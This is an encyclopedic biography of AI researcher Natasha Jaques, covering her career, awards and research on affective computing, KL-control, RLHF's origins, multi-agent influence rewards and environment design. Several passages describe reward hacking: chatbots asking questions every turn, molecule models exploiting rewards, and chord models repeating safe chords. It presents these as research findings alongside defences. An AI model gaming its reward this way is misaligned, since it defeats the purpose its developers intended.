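# Natasha Jaques: career and research from the MIT Media Lab to the University of Washington and Google DeepMind

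## Career, posts and awards

Natasha Jaques is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems can learn from people and from one another. She is an assistant professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, where she leads the Social Reinforcement Learning lab, and a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. She earned her first degrees in computer science and psychology and her PhD at the MIT Media Lab. Jaques says her research is motivated by how humans and animals adapt quickly to new circumstances by learning from others, which AI systems might also be able to do.

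### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning (RL), training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. For a car learning to drive in a simulator, the designers might add a point for every hundred metres of safe driving and subtract a thousand for a collision. The car's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An untrained policy might give even odds to driving on and pulling over when an ambulance comes up behind. After each run, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward and lowers it for those that led to less. The aim is to maximise the total reward over the run, so the car can learn to lose a little time now to avoid a crash later.

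Collisions are easy to count, but nobody has a formula for considerate driving or good conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. Passengers might watch two recorded drives and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward used to train the car. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, with people judging replies instead of drives.

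Jaques used the example of an ambulance to explain social reinforcement learning, her name for RL that uses information from other agents or from people, in "The Sky's the Limit," an interview with the University of Regina's alumni magazine, *Degrees*. If the other cars are pulling over, an autonomous car should take the cue and pull over too.

### Education

Jaques graduated from the University of Regina, in Canada, in 2012 with a BSc in computer science and a BA in psychology. She told Degrees that she arrived with no idea what to study, and that a professor pointed out that one extra year would earn her both degrees. Howard Hamilton, the computer science professor who gave Jaques her first research work, recalled that halfway through her first year she already planned to earn both degrees and then do a PhD at MIT. The two accounts could both be true if she received the advice about the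 extra year early on.

In her first year she worked under Hamilton on RL and on genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection. She says that experience led her to graduate school. She also tutored first-year students, and sat through the introductory computing course four times to do so. The department hired her to teach the course on the day she graduated.

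Jaques completed an MSc in computer science at the University of British Columbia in 2014. She then joined Rosalind Picard's Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab as a research assistant. Affective computing is the study of machines that recognise, interpret or respond to human emotion, and Jaques had degrees in both of the subjects it draws on. As a doctoral student she interned at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research teams, and at DeepMind, then a separate AI laboratory. She was also a mentor in the OpenAI Scholars programme. The University of Illinois' *Natasha Jaques*, a biography from those years, lists all three roles. Jaques has also taken part in Girls Who Code, and she told Degrees that she had been the only woman in computer science classes of 30 to 40 students.

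Sources differ on the year of Jaques's PhD. Jaques herself gives 2019, as does *Natasha Jaques*, the University of Washington's notice of her appointment. MIT's library dates her thesis, *Social and affective machine learning*, to February 2020, and MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* lists her as "PhD '20". She defended the thesis on 31 July 2019, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Natasha Jaques Dissertation Defense* (2019), so 2019 is the year she finished the research and 2020 is the year on MIT's formal record. The committee named in the announcement included one member from each company where she had interned (Douglas Eck of Google Brain and Nando de Freitas of DeepMind), along with Joelle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook AI Research. In the thesis, Jaques argues that social learning, from people and from other AI agents, can help AI systems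 adapt better to new environments.

### Google, Berkeley and the University of Washington

Google Brain hired Jaques as a research scientist in 2019. From 2020 to 2022 she also held a visiting postdoctoral post at the University of California, Berkeley, in the group of reinforcement learning researcher Sergey Levine.

Biographical notes give Jaques three successive ranks at Google. She was a Research Scientist in November 2021, when Computer Vision News (2021) ran a feature on her doctorate. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Natasha Jaques*, lists her as a Senior Research Scientist who still holds the Berkeley post, so she was promoted between late 2021 and the end of 2022. Schmidt Sciences' *Natasha Jaques*, the profile accompanying her 2025 fellowship from that philanthropic organisation, gives the highest title, Staff Research Scientist. Google Research's *Natasha Jaques* is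 years out of date and still lists the lowest rank and the Berkeley post.

Jaques went from Google Brain to Google DeepMind through a reorganisation rather than a job change. On 20 April 2023, Google merged the Brain team with DeepMind into a single unit under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind, 2023). Ahead of her arrival in January 2024, the University of Washington was still introducing her as a senior research scientist from Google Brain.

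Jaques's best-supported current title at Google DeepMind is Staff Research Scientist. Later evidence suggests that she still works with the company, as the Social Reinforcement Learning lab's publication list includes a 2026 Google DeepMind technical report she wrote with ten co-authors.

She founded the lab at the Allen School in 2024, and it began work that January, when she took up the professorship. She has also taught a graduate class on social reinforcement learning there. She had planned for some years to hold university and industry posts together. When she spoke to Degrees, she was about to apply for faculty jobs and intended to remain an industry researcher, since many universities let professors spend 20% of their time on outside work.

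### Awards and fellowships

Several of Jaques's honours come from conferences, which count for more than journals in computer science but for less in most other academic fields. In the same interview, Jaques said this is because computer science moves fast and conferences publish results sooner.

The earliest major honour is the Best Demo award at the 2016 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS) in Barcelona. It went to Magenta, Google Brain's music-generation project, for a system that let visitors improvise with neural networks on a keyboard and drum pad. Magenta (2016) listed six networks in the demo, one of them fine-tuned with RL, a technique Jaques worked on for music. *Interactive musical improvisation with Magenta* (2016) thanks her and Elliot Waite for help with model development. The demo also needed a custom music interface, a visualisation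 and considerable engineering. The University of Illinois biography accurately calls Jaques "part of the team", though later notes tend to describe the award as one for her work.

Her part in the next one is much larger. In 2019 ICML gave an honourable mention for best paper to Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), for *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about rewarding AI agents for influencing one another. Jaques is the first of its eight authors. The conference received 3,424 submissions and accepted 774. It named two best papers and seven honourable mentions, which OxCSML (2019), an Oxford research group with two papers among the seven, translated into the top 0.26% of submissions. (That percentage counts all nine papers together.)

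*Personalized Multitask Learning for Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Stress, and Health* (2017), a paper from Picard's group, won an award from the journal *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*. Sara Taylor and Jaques contributed equally to the paper, with three co-authors. It fits prediction models to individuals while still using data from everyone in the study. The MIT Media Lab and most biographies call the award "Best of Collection", while Jaques's own page for the paper calls it "Best Paper". "Best of Collection" is the safer name. The journal must have made the award by 2022, because it appears in the MIT Technology Review biography from her Berkeley period.

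On 1 October 2021, Jaques received the Outstanding PhD Dissertation Award of the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC) at the field's main conference (MIT Media Lab, *Natasha Jaques wins AAAC Outstanding PhD Dissertation Award 2021*, 2021). The prize is for recent doctoral graduates working on affective computing, a much smaller pool than the whole of machine learning, but it is the only honour listed here that recognises her doctoral research as a body of work. Under the 2026 rules in AAAC's *Awards*, candidates may date their PhD from their examination, their graduation or the final acceptance of the thesis, and Jaques's PhD has two possible years depending on which is used.

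Jaques's 2025 AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, listed under alignment, funds future research on AI that helps people without manipulating them. Schmidt Sciences' *AI & Advanced Computing* describes AI2050 as a five-year, $125 million commitment by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Fellows imagine that AI has proved hugely beneficial by 2050 and work on a problem that someone had to solve to reach that outcome. Jaques's cohort has 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, bringing the programme's total to 99, according to the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025). Schmidt Sciences says the 28 fellows are eligible for more than $18 million in total, an average of about $640,000 each, though senior and early-career awards may differ in size. Early-career funding lasts three years, according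 to Princeton University's *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences* (2025), which reports on two others in the cohort.

### Workshop prizes and the lab's honours

Biographies of Jaques often do not distinguish these honours from workshop prizes. Her best-paper prizes at NeurIPS came from workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to the conference, with their own organisers and reviewers. A best-paper prize at a workshop normally involves far fewer competitors than one from the main conference.

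The oldest award is from the 2016 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning for healthcare. The MIT Media Lab credits it to Jaques, Taylor, Ehimwenma Nosakhare, Akane Sano and Picard, the same five people who wrote the 2017 mood-prediction paper. Jaques lists the two prizes together under the journal article, but the workshop prize came a year before it and presumably went to an earlier version. Another best-paper award came later from a NeurIPS workshop on cooperative AI, and Schmidt Sciences also lists awards from workshops on conversational AI and on responsible, human-centric AI.

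Since 2024, most new entries have been for papers written with students and collaborators. The Social Reinforcement Learning lab reports the entries and percentages below. An "oral" or "spotlight" is a talk slot, rather than a prize, that a conference reserves for a small share of accepted papers.

| Work | Main-conference recognition | Workshop or other prize |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised reward learning for language models (VPL) | Spotlight at NeurIPS (top 2%) | Best-paper nomination, Pluralistic Alignment workshop |
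| Multi-agent RL for assigning satellites to tasks | Oral at AAAI, a general AI conference (top 5%) | |
| Robots that play table tennis against people | Best-paper nomination at ICRA, a robotics conference | |
| *Cross-Environment Cooperation* | Oral at ICML 2025 (top 1%) | |
| *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* | | Outstanding Paper, AIA workshop at COLM 2025, a language-modelling conference |
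| *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* | | Best Paper, LAW workshop at NeurIPS 2025 |
| *Curiosity Reward for Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue* | Accepted at NeurIPS | Madrona Prize, at an Allen School research showcase |

Sources differ on whether Jaques's work won a best-paper award at the workshop on pluralistic alignment or was only nominated for one. Pluralistic alignment means fitting AI behaviour to people whose preferences differ, instead of to one average preference. Schmidt Sciences lists the workshop among those where her work won the award, but does not name the paper. Her lab names VPL and claims only a nomination. The nomination is better supported, because the lab identifies the paper and has little reason to understate its own prizes.

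## Learning from human reactions at MIT and Google Brain

### Predicting mood, stress and health

Much of Jaques's early work in Picard's group was about recognising people's feelings, which a machine has to do before it can learn from them. In the prize-winning 2017 paper that Jaques co-led, Taylor and colleagues used surveys, wearable sensors, smartphone logs and weather data to try to predict people's mood, stress and health the next day.

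A single model for everyone worked badly. Jaques wrote in Computer Vision News that what stresses one person can have the opposite effect on another. If an evening of phone calls cheers up one student and exhausts another, a model fitted to both will predict something in between and be wrong about each. A separate model for each student would avoid this but have very little data to learn from.

Multi-task learning trains a model on several related prediction problems at once, so that data for one can help with the others. Jaques and Taylor used it in 2015 to predict happiness, stress, energy and health. By 2017 they were also treating prediction for each person as a separate problem. In their neural network, everyone shares the early layers, which learn patterns common to the whole group, while the final layers are specific to each person. In *Wellbeing*, her own list of these studies, Jaques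 reports a 13 to 23% improvement in prediction accuracy.

In *Predicting Tomorrow’s Mood, Health, and Stress Level using Personalized Multitask Learning*, Jaques, Rudovic and colleagues (2017) personalised two types of model, a neural network and a Gaussian process, which is a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Each significantly outperformed its one-size-fits-all version. In another project, Jaques, Taylor, Sano and Picard built a network that fills in missing data when people forget to wear their sensors, so that the predictions can continue.

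### The argument of the thesis

The wellbeing studies became the third part of the thesis, after parts on AI agents that learn from one another and on learning from people. In the thesis, Jaques argues that systems should learn from implicit signals, such as facial expressions and the sentiment of what people write. She considers asking people to label what they like slow and cumbersome, and reports that implicit signals also work better.

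In a small 2018 experiment, Jaques and six co-authors showed people a neural network's sketches of subjects including cats, crabs and rhinoceroses, recorded their facial expressions, and used these to adjust the network. Jaques (2021) says in *Congrats, Doctor!* that fewer than 70 samples were enough for a significant improvement. She reports in *Affective Computing* that people rated the adjusted network's drawings significantly higher.

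However, smiles and sentiment are only rough signs of what people want, and RL tends to find ways of earning high reward that defeat the reward's purpose. This is called reward hacking, and Jaques had already worked on a defence against it for music.

### Sequence Tutor

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) started with a neural network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. The network predicted 92% of notes correctly in songs held back for testing, but the tunes it composed were dull and aimless. In those tunes, 63.3% of the notes were part of a stretch where one note was repeated excessively.

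The team wrote rewards based on a composition textbook. The network earned points for staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs, and lost 100 points whenever it repeated a note too often. The team did not think these rules captured good music, and a network trained on them alone could forget everything it had learned from real songs.

Jaques and her co-authors therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network as the prior policy, the model trained on data before RL begins. They trained a second network to maximise

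E[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

Here q is the new policy, p is the prior policy, and E[r] is the average reward of the new policy's melodies. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours notes that are unlikely under the prior policy. A smaller constant c gives the rewards more weight. RL that maximises reward while penalising KL divergence from an earlier, trusted policy is called KL-control.

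In a simple example, a model chooses between two notes. The prior policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The reward is 0 for the first note and 1 for the second, and c is 0.5, the value used for the melodies. The best policy multiplies each prior probability by exp(r/c) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the first note's value is still 0.9, since exp(0) is 1, and the second's is 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

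| Policy | Probabilities | E[r]/c | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the prior policy | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best compromise | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Always play the rewarded note | 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

Putting the reward above everything else is the worst of the three. If c falls to 0.1, the prior policy has almost no effect, and the optimal policy plays the rewarded note more than 99.9% of the time.

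A melody is a long series of such choices, each affecting the rewards available later. To handle this, the team compared three variants of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each possible action. KL-control came from earlier research in control theory. The team's contribution was to use it with deep networks to improve a model already trained on data.

All three algorithms cut excessively repeated notes from 63.3% to 0.03% or less and raised the share of notes in a motif from 5.9% to about 70% or more. Other measures were mixed. G-learning put 28.7% of its notes outside the key, compared with 0.1% for the original network. None of the three became more likely to give a melody a single highest note, which the authors attributed to the small reward for it, 3 points.

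The team also collected 192 ratings from people comparing pairs of melodies online. Listeners significantly preferred all three versions of Sequence Tutor to the original network. They did not hear a network trained on the rules without the KL penalty, so the ratings don't measure how much the penalty contributed. The evidence for that comes from the prior policy's probabilities, by which the network trained only on the rules ended up choosing notes about as predictable as random picks from the 38 options. All three versions with the prior policy stayed closer to real songs.

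The same method did less well at designing drug-like molecules, which the network wrote as strings of characters. The share of valid molecules rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%. Scores for ease of synthesis improved, but a broader score for resemblance to real drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the network tended to write simple molecules with many carbon atoms. The team also found that the network could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbons, and added penalties to prevent this. A prior policy evidently does not make up for a badly chosen reward, especially if that policy also gives the exploit a high probability, as it did with carbon.

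Jaques was the first of six authors and had affiliations with both Google Brain and MIT. The code went into Magenta's public software.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) combined KL-control with implicit signals. The MIT team put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a reply. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed record, without live conversations. Developers can test such a chatbot before releasing it, which matters if users might teach it to be offensive.

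Q-learning is unreliable when it learns from a fixed record of conversations. The chatbot chooses each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and most words rarely or never appear in a given context in the record, so some of their estimated rewards will be far too high by chance. Trying those words in new conversations would correct the estimates, but a chatbot confined to old conversations can't do this. The KL penalty helps by steering the chatbot towards words to which a language model trained on ordinary dialogue gives a high probability.

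Most of the rewards came from the users' side of the conversation. The team measured the sentiment of each message, the length of the conversation, the number of words typed and the amount of laughter, counted as the number of "ha"s. They also rewarded replies close in meaning to the user's message. Another reward, for asking questions, depended only on what the chatbot said.

Without the KL penalty, the chatbot hacked its reward by asking a question every turn and making every reply as long as the system allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more natural sentences and became cheerful and polite, presumably because users had responded well to that in the recorded conversations.

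Ninety people talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The chatbot without the penalty averaged a total of 11.9 out of 35. The chatbots with the penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, a significant improvement. Their conversation was still poor, and the best average score for quality was 2.6.

To find out which signals were most useful, the team trained a separate chatbot on each reward, using the KL penalty every time. They also trained one on users' upvotes and downvotes of individual replies.

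| Reward | Average total rating |
|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.4 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.7 |
| Change from negative to positive sentiment | 13.6 |
| Conversation length | 13.6 |
| Manual votes | 13.0 |
| User's laughter | 13.0 |
| Similarity to the user's message | 12.4 |

Sentiment did better than manual votes, although the margins of error overlap. The table is weaker support for implicit signals in general. Laughter did no better than votes, and the runner-up was the reward for asking questions, which does not depend on the user's reaction. Votes were also at a disadvantage because users seldom cast them. The experiment shows that a plentiful signal can be more useful in practice than a scarce one, but it does not show that an implicit signal is more informative than a vote.

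Although the KL penalty prevented much of the damage that RL would otherwise have done, training on the human signals did not raise the chatbots' quality ratings above those of the prior policy, the language model the researchers had started from. It did draw more positive reactions from users. Jaques and colleagues report this comparison in a footnote and suggest that their rewards covered only part of what makes a good conversation. A revised version of the paper, to which Jaques and Judy Hanwen Shen contributed equally, appeared in 2020 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

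### What RLHF owes to this work

RLHF for language models combines a learned reward with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Jaques's work is a direct source for the penalty, but the method of learning the reward came from elsewhere.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI credit both Sequence Tutor and the chatbot study for the KL penalty. They trained the language model GPT-2 to maximise a learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from its original version. Multiplying the Sequence Tutor objective by c gives the same formula, with c in place of β. OpenAI also used the penalty to keep the reward model's scores reliable. A reward model learns from a limited range of texts and may give meaningless scores to very different ones, so the language model has to stay close to its original version.

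*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also includes the KL penalty and cites the chatbot study for it. It lists the same study among earlier uses of human feedback in dialogue, and Sequence Tutor among work that uses RL to improve automatic scores. Both OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimization, an RL method that updates the policy in small steps, rather than Jaques's Q-learning algorithms.

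Ziegler and colleagues credit the idea of a learned reward to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). That team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which was better, and used the answers to learn a reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues built on research into learning from human preferences dating back to at least 2011.

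Sequence Tutor, published the same year, took its training rewards from written rules, not human feedback. People rated only the finished melodies. The 2019 chatbots learned from people, but mostly through formulas the researchers had chosen, such as counting laughter, rather than through a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

OpenAI also went against the thesis's main recommendation. The chatbot study cites Christiano's method as an example of explicit feedback, which it argues does not scale. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries, made largely by paid workers. Paid comparisons had scaled well enough for their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human feedback, to beat one about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Jaques therefore has a strong claim to have helped bring one standard component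 into RLHF, but "foundational to RLHF" describes her part too broadly.

### Reward hacking in live music

Jaques later returned to music and found a case where the KL penalty was not enough. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes would come next. Yusong Wu is the first author of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and Jaques and Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang share the senior role.

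It builds on ReaLchords, a 2024 system that Jaques also worked on. ReaLchords learned to harmonise through RL, with rewards for chords that fitted the melody. The easiest way to earn that reward is to repeat a few safe chords, and one musician complained that the system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

The new method adds a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The model gets extra reward for sequences that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator can easily detect endless repetition, so the model no longer benefits from it. If the model copied a realistic progression and ignored the melody, it would lose the reward for harmony.

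If the discriminator improves too fast, it rejects everything and the model learns nothing from it. Wu and colleagues therefore start with one discriminator update for every five model updates. After 200 steps, they update the discriminator only when the model has been fooling it often enough. Their threshold corresponds to the discriminator assigning a sequence about a 63% probability of being real.

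They tested the models on melodies kept out of training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Variety is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the chords.

| Model | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on songs only, without RL | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 |
| New method without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| New method | 0.497 | 26.6 |
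| Chords from the original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without sacrificing harmony. All the RL models in the table also had a KL penalty, but the new method gave it a weight of only 0.001. A heavier penalty might have preserved more variety, perhaps at some cost to harmony.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They rated the new one significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Its average score for matching their melody was also the highest, but not significantly so. They did not try the version without the discriminator. The ReaLchords model they played with had learned from one collection of songs instead of three, so some of their preference may be due to the new system's broader training data.

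## Learning from other agents at DeepMind, Google Brain and Berkeley

### Why learning agents fail to coordinate

Sequence Tutor and the chatbots each had a single learner. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning systems act in the same environment and affect one another. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) describes two difficulties: each agent sees only part of the environment, and the environment is non-stationary, meaning it keeps changing as the other agents learn. For example, a driver who has learned to go first at a crossroads because everyone else gives way will crash once the others learn to go first too.

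Agents may also lack any reason to cooperate. During her DeepMind internship, Jaques and colleagues studied this in two games for *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation*, which later earned the ICML honourable mention. In both, five agents collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. Each agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all do better if everyone cooperates. An agent can also fire a beam, which loses it one point and takes 50 from whoever it hits.

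### Rewarding influence

The paper's proposal was to pay agents for changing what other agents do. Agent k's reward at each step is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β set the weight of each. Influence is a sum over every other agent j:

c = Σ KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's next action, aⱼ, given what j observes, sⱼ, and what k has just done, aₖ. The second describes what j would do without knowing k's action. To calculate it, the algorithm replaces k's action with each counterfactual alternative, keeps everything else fixed, and records j's probabilities each time. It then averages them, giving more weight to the actions k was more likely to take. The KL divergence between the two distributions is k's influence on j.

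Suppose k moves 20% of the time and otherwise stands still. Agent j goes north with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still. On average, j goes north with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If k moves, its influence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.74) ≈ 0.92

If k stands still, the same calculation gives only 0.08, because j behaves much as it usually would. If j ignored k, both values would be zero. The weighted average, 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.08, is about 0.25. This is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other.

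In the game Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still the rest of the time, while the other agents wandered about. When it moved, a neighbour could therefore tell that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own field of view.

The team tested three versions. The basic version needs direct access to the other agents' networks. In the second, agents send one another symbols, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and uses those predictions to answer the counterfactual question, so it can train independently. The main baseline was A3C, a standard RL algorithm. Each version also had a control with the same extra inputs or network parts but no influence reward. The influence agents generally earned more reward than these controls. The table gives the group's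 total reward at the end of training.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's, which requires them to see one another's rewards. Influence agents need to see only actions. In each game, the best version of the influence method beat inequity aversion, but no single version did so in both games.

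For Harvest, Jaques and colleagues excluded training runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, as earlier researchers had done. Such a failure raises the group's total reward because fewer agents are depleting the supply. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the reward, and influence still scored higher.

### When influence is harmful

The influence reward depends on how much another agent's behaviour changes, whether or not the change helps that agent. An agent could presumably earn it by blocking another agent's path or threatening to use the beam.

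In a small test, one agent started inside a locked box and another could either free it or keep eating apples. The influence agent opened the box in 88% of runs and the A3C agent in none. This confirms that the reward works as designed, but is weak evidence that rewarding influence makes agents kind, because opening the box was also the obvious way to influence the trapped agent.

The authors acknowledge that agents may influence one another in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the weight given to influence. They argue that the version with messages addresses this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and only the game's own rewards train its actions, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup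 and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument also assumes that agents meet repeatedly, so that a speaker that sends false information will be ignored. The authors note that this protection may not exist when agents meet only once.

### Learning from experts

An agent can also learn by watching skilled agents. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary RL agents mostly fail to do this, even with experts in view. The team, with Jaques as senior author, restricted the training environments and gave the agents a second objective, learning to predict how their environment would change. The agents then learned to take cues from experts, including new experts in unfamiliar environments. Agents that had trained partly with others and partly alone performed better on their own than agents that had always trained alone. In *Social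 Learning*, Jaques lists this as the paper that won the prize at the cooperative AI workshop.

The method did not improve results in a harder world. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested it in a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 possible achievements. Agents averaged 15.44 achievements whether they used the method with an expert in view or learned without seeing the expert. However, the expert averaged only 15.84, so there was little to gain from copying it. In a separate experiment without experts, four agents used one another's work. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if agents chose tables at random.

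### PAIRED

At Berkeley, Jaques worked on using other agents to create a learner's training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem unsupervised environment design. Developers specify what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings to train on. Michael Dennis and Jaques contributed equally to the paper, which has five other authors.

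The simplest approach, domain randomisation, places the walls at random, which rarely produces anything like a real maze. A purely adversarial designer, rewarded whenever the learner does badly, can simply wall off the goal. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, adds a second learner. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train, and the antagonist attempts the same mazes. The designer's reward is the protagonist's regret:

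Regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Strictly, regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, but nobody knows that policy in advance, so the antagonist stands in for it.

In the paper's mazes, an agent that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and one that fails scores 0. The table applies this to three invented mazes with a limit of 250 steps.

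| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret | Adversarial designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room: both arrive in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Goal walled off: neither arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor: only the antagonist arrives, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

The adversarial designer gets as much reward for the impossible maze as for the corridor, so its reward doesn't encourage it to keep the task solvable. PAIRED's designer is rewarded only for the corridor. If the corridor were longer and the antagonist needed 150 steps, regret would fall to 0.46. The designer therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns the corridor, regret there shrinks and the designer has to find a harder maze.

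Dennis and colleagues match each of the three approaches to a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Random design corresponds to treating all possibilities as equally likely, and adversarial design to preparing for the worst outcome. PAIRED corresponds to minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible regret. They proved that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, and if the designer and antagonist also could not do better by changing their strategies together. The proof does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium. When success and failure are clearly distinct and some policy can succeed in every solvable environment, a minimax-regret policy will also succeed in all of them.

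In the experiments, the designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 169 squares. The agents saw only a five-by-five area. The team then tested them on new mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. Agents from all three methods coped with most of the simple layouts. On a hard test called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for adversarial design and none for random design. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did.

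The team also trained a simulated hopping robot while a designer applied forces to its joints. At full strength, the adversarial designer pushed the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's designer kept the task feasible, and robots trained with PAIRED performed better under changes in mass and friction.

### Later methods

PAIRED's designer is hard to train because it receives no reward until it has finished a whole maze and both agents have attempted it, and the agents keep changing. It is also sensitive to how developers set up its choices. When Dennis and colleagues had it fill the grid square by square, the mazes that agents solved had paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. They suspected that the designer's early, random mazes were mostly impossible, so neither it nor the agents had anything to learn from.

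In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) got better results than PAIRED without a learned designer. Their method generates mazes at random, estimates the regret in each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains only on the stored ones. Well before 250 million training steps, its agents significantly outperformed PAIRED agents that had trained for 3 billion. They also found that PAIRED could fail badly in a car-racing game. Its designer found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became simpler, and the protagonist still drove poorly on them.

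Other researchers have kept the regret objective while changing how the algorithm finds or measures it:

- ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small edits to environments that already have high regret.
- Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, kept PAIRED's designer but rewarded more varied behaviour and let the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods in several environments.
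- Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, addressed a flaw in the objective itself. Some environments have regret that no amount of training can remove, and a designer that keeps choosing them stops the agent from improving elsewhere. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, continues learning past that point.
- *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) offers a better estimate of regret for complex tasks, where computing it exactly is infeasible.

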